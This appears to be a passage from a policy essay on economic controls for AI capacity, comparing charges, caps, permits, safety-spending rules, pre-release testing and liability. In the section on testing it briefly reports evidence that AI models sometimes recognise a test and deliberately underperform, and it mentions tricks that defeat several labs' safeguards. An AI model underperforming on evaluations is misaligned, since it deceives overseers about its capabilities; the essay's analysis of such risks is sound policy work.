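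Spain offers more encouraging evidence. From 2000, its regulator made banks set aside extra provisions in good times as a buffer they could use when loans went bad. In a working-paper version of *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues estimated that an extra percentage point of buffer raised a bank's credit to firms by about 9 percentage points in bad times. Even so, the buffers did not prevent a severe banking crisis in Spain.

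Lenders not covered by a rule can also replace some of the lending it prevents. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek tested this in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), using UK data from 1998 to 2007. Regulators set capital requirements for each bank individually, but these did not apply to the UK branches of foreign banks. When requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the reduction.

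Leakage could easily be larger for AI, because private credit funds and bond investors already finance much of the construction. Leakage isn't always harmful, since an insurer that can hold a loan for 15 years is less likely to sell in a panic than a bank that depends on short-term funding. But if the loan moves to a fund that has borrowed from a bank, the rule has mostly made the risk harder to see. This is the best reason to attach limits to the loan, as a minimum haircut does, and not only to the type of lender.

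### A race that firms pay for in cash

All these rules address the harm that debt does in a bust, but they may barely affect a race for market share. In the earlier example, five firms invested $324 billion, while $100 billion would have maximised their joint profit. If they paid in cash, a tax on borrowing would not change their investment. If they borrowed the full amount, a tax of 0.8 cents per dollar would reduce the total by only about $5 billion.

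A debt tax could also favour hyperscalers, because a specialised cloud firm that borrowed would pay the tax and a hyperscaler that used its own cash would not. The hyperscaler might then take some of the smaller firm's customers and build the data centres itself. This would make forced sales less likely, but the industry could end up with as much AI capacity as before. The risk of accidents would then be the same unless the new owner used that capacity more safely.

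## Which advance controls on AI capacity would the models justify?

A government would need rules for AI capacity itself to restrain firms that pay for data centres in cash. Such rules could slow investment or make it safer at the same pace, but a rule that achieves one may do little for the other.

### Slower investment or safer investment?

Suppose firms could install 100,000 chips. The yearly profit from a chip depends on its use and is spread evenly between $0 and $5,000. Each chip causes outsiders $2,000 of expected harm a year. If the owner spends $600 a year testing the AI agents that run on it, the expected harm falls to $500.

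| | Chips installed | Profit, before any charge | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100,000 | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Charge of $2,000 per chip | 60,000 | $210 million | $120 million | $90 million |
| Compulsory testing | 88,000 | $194 million | $44 million | $150 million |
| Compulsory testing and a charge of $500 | 78,000 | $191 million | $39 million | $152 million |

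The $2,000 charge equals the harm from an untested chip, but owners pay it whether or not they test, so none of them test. Compulsory testing produces a much larger gain than the charge and leaves more chips in use. Adding a charge to compulsory testing removes another 10,000 chips and increases the gain by only about $2 million.

The result depends on how much testing reduces the harm. If testing only reduced it to $1,800, testing would cost more than it saved, and the charge would be the better policy. The case for slower investment is therefore strongest when nobody knows how to make AI safer at a reasonable cost.

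One charge can correct several errors in the amount of capacity, because their effects can be added together. If each chip also gave customers $1,500 more than they paid, the right charge on an untested chip would be $500. A charge of $2,000 would then leave society $20 million worse off than no rule, because it would stop many chips that do more good than harm.

But a charge per chip cannot also correct how firms finance the chips, how carefully they test, or how early they release a model, because none of these choices changes the charge. The economist Jan Tinbergen's rule is that a government generally needs as many policy instruments as it has separate goals.

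| Control | Error it can correct | What the regulator measures | What the regulator has to know | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity charge | Too much capacity | Computing power installed | Net harm from one more unit | Building abroad |
| Cap with tradable permits | Too much capacity, when harm rises steeply | Computing power installed | The total at which harm becomes steep | Building abroad |
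| Minimum safety spending | Too little care for a given capacity | Audited spending and hours of testing | Which work actually reduces risk | Relabelling ordinary work as safety |
| Testing before release | Releasing a model too early | Test results | Which results predict harm | Using the model internally |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Ignoring harm to identifiable victims | Damage after an accident | Who caused it | Harm that nobody can trace |

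### Taxing capacity

A capacity charge is the most direct way to reduce total investment, including investment meant to take customers from rivals. To set the rate, a regulator would need to estimate the harm from another unit of capacity and subtract the benefits to people outside the firm. The BIS estimate of overinvestment is not enough for this, because it seems to leave out customers' gains.

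*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* compares several things a government could tax. A tax on the text that AI services produce for users would miss the training of new models. A tax on rented computing time would cover training, but a firm could avoid it by building its own data centre, unless the tax also applied to internal use. An electricity tax would cover everything inside a data centre, including work unrelated to AI. It would also limit AI less as chips became more efficient, since doubling the computing done per kilowatt-hour would halve the tax on each computation.

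Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin proposed an electricity tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce data centres' pollution. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would pay about $456 million a year. That is roughly 1 per cent of its $41 billion construction cost, if Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a smaller campus scales up. A firm racing for a large share of the AI market might pay the tax and build anyway.

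American politicians have mostly proposed taxes with other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public wealth fund. It would share out the gains from AI, but a one-time tax hardly changes the cost of each additional chip. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

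Ohio's rule for large data centres targets a specific problem more closely. Data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This discourages speculative requests that would leave other customers paying for unused power lines, and it does so without taxing AI in general.

A charge doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation model, the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social costs, so a tax that closes half the gap removes three-quarters of the loss. But a tax twice as large as it should be leaves society no better off than no tax, and a tax on something that firms already do too little of makes matters worse. In Pinter's model, that could happen if the charge fell on the wrong sector. This would be hard to avoid, because an owner can switch a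 chip from one sector's work to another's after paying the charge.

### A charge or a cap?

A government could instead fix the total amount of capacity and let firms trade permits for it. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared fixed prices with fixed quantities for a regulator who is unsure of firms' costs. Applied to AI capacity, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ²(c − d) / (2c²)

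Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about how much capacity is worth to firms. The value of another unit falls by c with each unit installed, and the harm from another unit rises by d. A charge is better if c is larger than d, and a cap is better if d is larger.

Suppose a regulator expects the best total capacity to be 100 gigawatts. At that level, another gigawatt is worth $10 billion to firms and does $10 billion of expected harm. Each further gigawatt is worth $0.1 billion less than the one before. The regulator sets either a charge of $10 billion per gigawatt or a cap of 100 gigawatts, then discovers that every gigawatt is worth $1 billion more to firms than expected.

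| | Harm rises slowly | Harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in harm from one gigawatt to the next | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Best total | 108 gigawatts | 102 gigawatts |
| Total under the charge | 110 gigawatts | 110 gigawatts |
| Total under the cap | 100 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| Loss from using the charge | $0.2 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Loss from using the cap | $4.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

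The losses would be the same if each gigawatt were worth $1 billion less than expected. The charge is $4 billion better than the cap when harm rises slowly, because it lets firms respond to what they know about the value of AI, but the cap is $20 billion better when harm rises steeply, because even a little excess capacity is then dangerous.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that the government can raise the rate of the charge as the harm grows instead of keeping it fixed. In the steep case, the rate would be $10 billion at 100 gigawatts and $10.8 billion at 102. Firms would stop at 102, which is close to the right amount, even though the regulator had misjudged the value of AI. Kaplow and Shavell add that uncertainty about harm doesn't by itself favour a cap, since the government can base the rate on expected harm.

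With several firms, the rate depends on what they all build, so no firm knows its bill in advance. Kaplow and Shavell think firms would learn to predict it after a few reporting periods, as they predict the prices of materials. That is plausible for weekly emissions from a factory, but less so for data centres that take years to build. A government could let firms reserve capacity before construction, and it could publish the running total.

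Another reason to favour a cap is that if AI turns out to be more capable than expected, it will probably be both more valuable and more dangerous. A fixed charge would then let firms expand just when expansion does the most harm. Weitzman's formula can include this link. If a gigawatt does $0.5 billion more harm whenever it is worth $1 billion more than expected, the cap is $1 billion better even in the slow case. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* challenges the view that taxes are better than caps for climate policy on similar grounds, since new technology affects both the cost of cutting pollution and the damage from it.

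A regulator may also care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (2026) finds that this caution supports quantity limits, even when the regulator could use any tax schedule.

Nobody knows how steeply the danger from AI rises with capacity, or whether there is a threshold. The danger also depends on the methods and safeguards developers use, so a cap that was safe one year might be too loose the next. A charge that rises with total capacity would be a reasonable compromise, because a government could start with a low rate and make the schedule steeper if it found evidence of a threshold.

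### Tradable permits for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the power that companies use for inference, meaning running finished models to answer queries. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce pollution and help smaller companies, rather than prevent accidents. They exclude training because they fear that limiting it would damage research.

In their model, more computing improves a company's results, but by less each time. A company chooses an amount of computing equal to

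(k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

where a is the cost of a unit of computing and k describes how quickly results improve. A permit price b raises the cost to a + b. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to 7.1. The cost is higher even for a company with spare permits, because it could have sold any permit that it uses.

This calculation treats each company's supply of permits as fixed. But Bornstein and Bedi would give each company free permits in proportion to the computing it already does, multiplied by a benchmark for power per computation. A company that doubled its computing would eventually get twice as many permits, so additional computing would cost less than the permit price suggests. The scheme would reward efficient computing, but it wouldn't set a fixed total. A cap meant to reduce accidents would need a fixed total and would also have to cover training.

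Free permits are meant to stop companies from moving abroad. Bornstein and Bedi think they would also help small, efficient companies, which could sell the permits they don't need. But a new company with no past computing might get very few. An extra unit of computing would cost it the same as an established rival, because the rival gives up a possible sale when it uses a free permit. The newcomer would still have to find cash for its first permits, which is hard if it cannot borrow. Reserving some permits for newcomers would reduce this problem.

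### Safety spending that rises with capacity

Bank capital requirements rise with the size and riskiness of a bank's loans. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar rule for the systems that laboratories use internally. The required precautions would depend on three measures:

- **Compute at risk** is the computing used to train a model, multiplied by a score for how independently it can act and another for how many systems and users it can affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1.
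- **Red-team hours** count the time experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access to it.
- **Alignment robustness** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A riskier model would need more testing, more independent audits, tighter limits on its access to networks and tools, or slower deployment. Testing hours would be weighted, and the weights matter a lot. With Mehta's illustrative figures, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent experts would count as 200 if they could use only a public interface, but as the full 1,000 if they could examine the model's internals.

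The rules would tighten when capabilities grew quickly across the industry, much as bank buffers rise in a credit boom. But Mehta scores independence and reach relative to the leading system of the day, so if every laboratory's systems became twice as independent, their scores would stay the same. The measure could therefore miss some of the industry-wide growth that a macroprudential rule is meant to respond to, although Mehta would also track tests for dangerous capabilities.

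This kind of rule makes investment safer without necessarily slowing it. It suits the problem in Pinter's model, where firms spend too little on checking their agents relative to what they spend on capacity. A simpler version would require firms to spend a fixed share of their capability investment on safety.

Firms could meet a spending rule partly by relabelling work they already do. Suppose a laboratory that spends $50 billion on capability must spend 5 per cent of that, or $2.5 billion, on safety. If it relabels $1.5 billion of ordinary quality checks as safety work, the rule adds only $1 billion of new work. Banks have done something similar by choosing favourable models to calculate their own risks. The latest Basel rules therefore stop a bank from reporting less than 72.5 per cent of the risk-weighted assets that a standard formula gives. Mehta would have regulators use standard scoring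 tables in the same way.

The comparison with bank capital also has a basic limit, because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, while hours of testing cover none of the losses from an accident. Mehta also acknowledges that safety has no balance sheet to audit, so precise-looking ratios could give false assurance.

Compliance costs could protect large companies from new rivals, so Mehta would put the strictest duties on laboratories whose failure would affect the whole industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The campaign group ControlAI would instead use computing thresholds and capability benchmarks, with an independent national regulator enforcing binding rules above them.

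### Letting the industry regulate itself

Another proposal based on finance is a private regulator like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Mark Thomas suggested an AI version in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026). Thomas argued that competition was preventing safety, and cited Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in making such commitments alone.

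Google proposed a body of this kind in June. According to Thomas's later article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also wanted one. Claims Journal (2026) reported that by July the White House chief of staff was reviewing a plan.

If rules bound every laboratory, none would have to fear losing customers by being careful. But an industry body would tend to protect its members' joint profit, which does not account for harm to outsiders. The government supervisor would have to represent those outsiders and prevent members from writing rules that kept newcomers out.

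Critics have concentrated on who would do the testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends evaluators with a record of serving the public interest, and agreements that bind companies to provide long-term funding and access to their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that OpenAI published in June for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes measurements, thresholds or assessors.

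In October, the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a voluntary path towards self-regulation that is in many ways a positive step but leaves questions unanswered.

### Testing before release

In a bank stress test, a regulator estimates whether a bank's capital would survive an imagined recession. The AI counterpart is a check before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping criminals attack computer networks.

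A common testing period reduces the pressure to release first. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes on 15 March. If both must wait 30 days for tests before release, the first keeps its two-week lead, and neither can gain by skipping the tests. The rule delays each release but does little to slow investment. It also does not cover models that laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable. Mehta cites evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

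Testing models one at a time can also miss a weakness that many of them share. Mehta proposes that a central coordinator watch for signs of shared weaknesses, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two laboratories' models within one reporting period.

In 2026, the United States moved towards testing AI models before release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the government also used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Claims Journal reported that both companies called the government's actions excessive.

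CBS News reported in September that officials had completed the framework in August but had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". An article in Just Security points out that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence and argues that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress.

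The order doesn't require a licence, but a laboratory that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its models may not feel free to refuse. The secrecy of the standard may matter more for safety than whether the order is called a licence. Laboratories can prepare for a known test by making their models safer, but an unknown standard mainly makes them cautious about offending officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticised the action against Anthropic for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

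Secrecy can also protect established companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules. The James Madison Institute worries that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI have shared models with the center since 2024. Voluntary testing would limit political abuse, but a laboratory could opt out when it was most rushed.

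The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Such modest laws can stop a laboratory from falling below industry practice, but they do little about risks that the whole industry already accepts.

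### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions, but it works poorly if they cannot pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a small laboratory has assets of $200 million and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. It can lose only $200 million, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million and halves the risk would save the laboratory only $1 million.

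If the law required full insurance, a fair premium would be $20 million. The laboratory would take the precaution because doing so would reduce the premium to $10 million. The insurer can offer this reduction only if it can verify the precaution, so it has a reason to inspect the laboratory.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the damage they cause. Compulsory insurance would therefore change their behaviour less than it would change a small laboratory's. The paper also warns that courts would probably not hold developers liable for harm from interactions among many AI systems, because it would be hard to prove who caused it. No insurer would survive the worst accidents, so insurance cannot replace rules aimed at them.

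Bornstein and Bedi mention a different approach, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. The government would already hold the money if something went wrong. But a small laboratory might not have the cash for a deposit large enough to matter, and the deposit would not cover harm that appeared after the refund.

### Moving abroad

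Stratfor warned that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. How much this weakens the case for controls depends on where the harm occurs. If a data centre moves abroad, the local community no longer has to pay for its power lines, but a dangerous model built abroad can still harm people anywhere.

Suppose a charge prevents 10 gigawatts of construction at home and firms build 4 gigawatts abroad instead. World capacity falls by 6 gigawatts. If each gigawatt abroad is 2.5 times as dangerous because safety rules there are weaker, the global risk doesn't fall, and the country has also lost the investment.

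Countries acting alone may also choose the wrong kind of control. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each jurisdiction does best by comparing its own costs with its own benefits. In the steep example above, each added gigawatt does $0.5 billion more harm than the last. A country that bears a tenth of the harm counts only $0.05 billion of that increase, less than the $0.1 billion by which the value of each added gigawatt falls. It would therefore choose a charge, although a cap would be better for all countries together.

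Mehta thinks an agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to discourage firms from moving. Governments could also collect a capacity charge from chipmakers when they sell the chips, so firms could not avoid it by moving their data centres. This would work only while buyers had no good supplier outside the agreement.

Open-weight models are harder to control. A capacity charge would still apply to the chips that run a downloaded model, but not to the model's training in a country without the charge. A regulator also could not make a foreign developer pay for safety tests or insurance if that developer did no business in the regulator's country.
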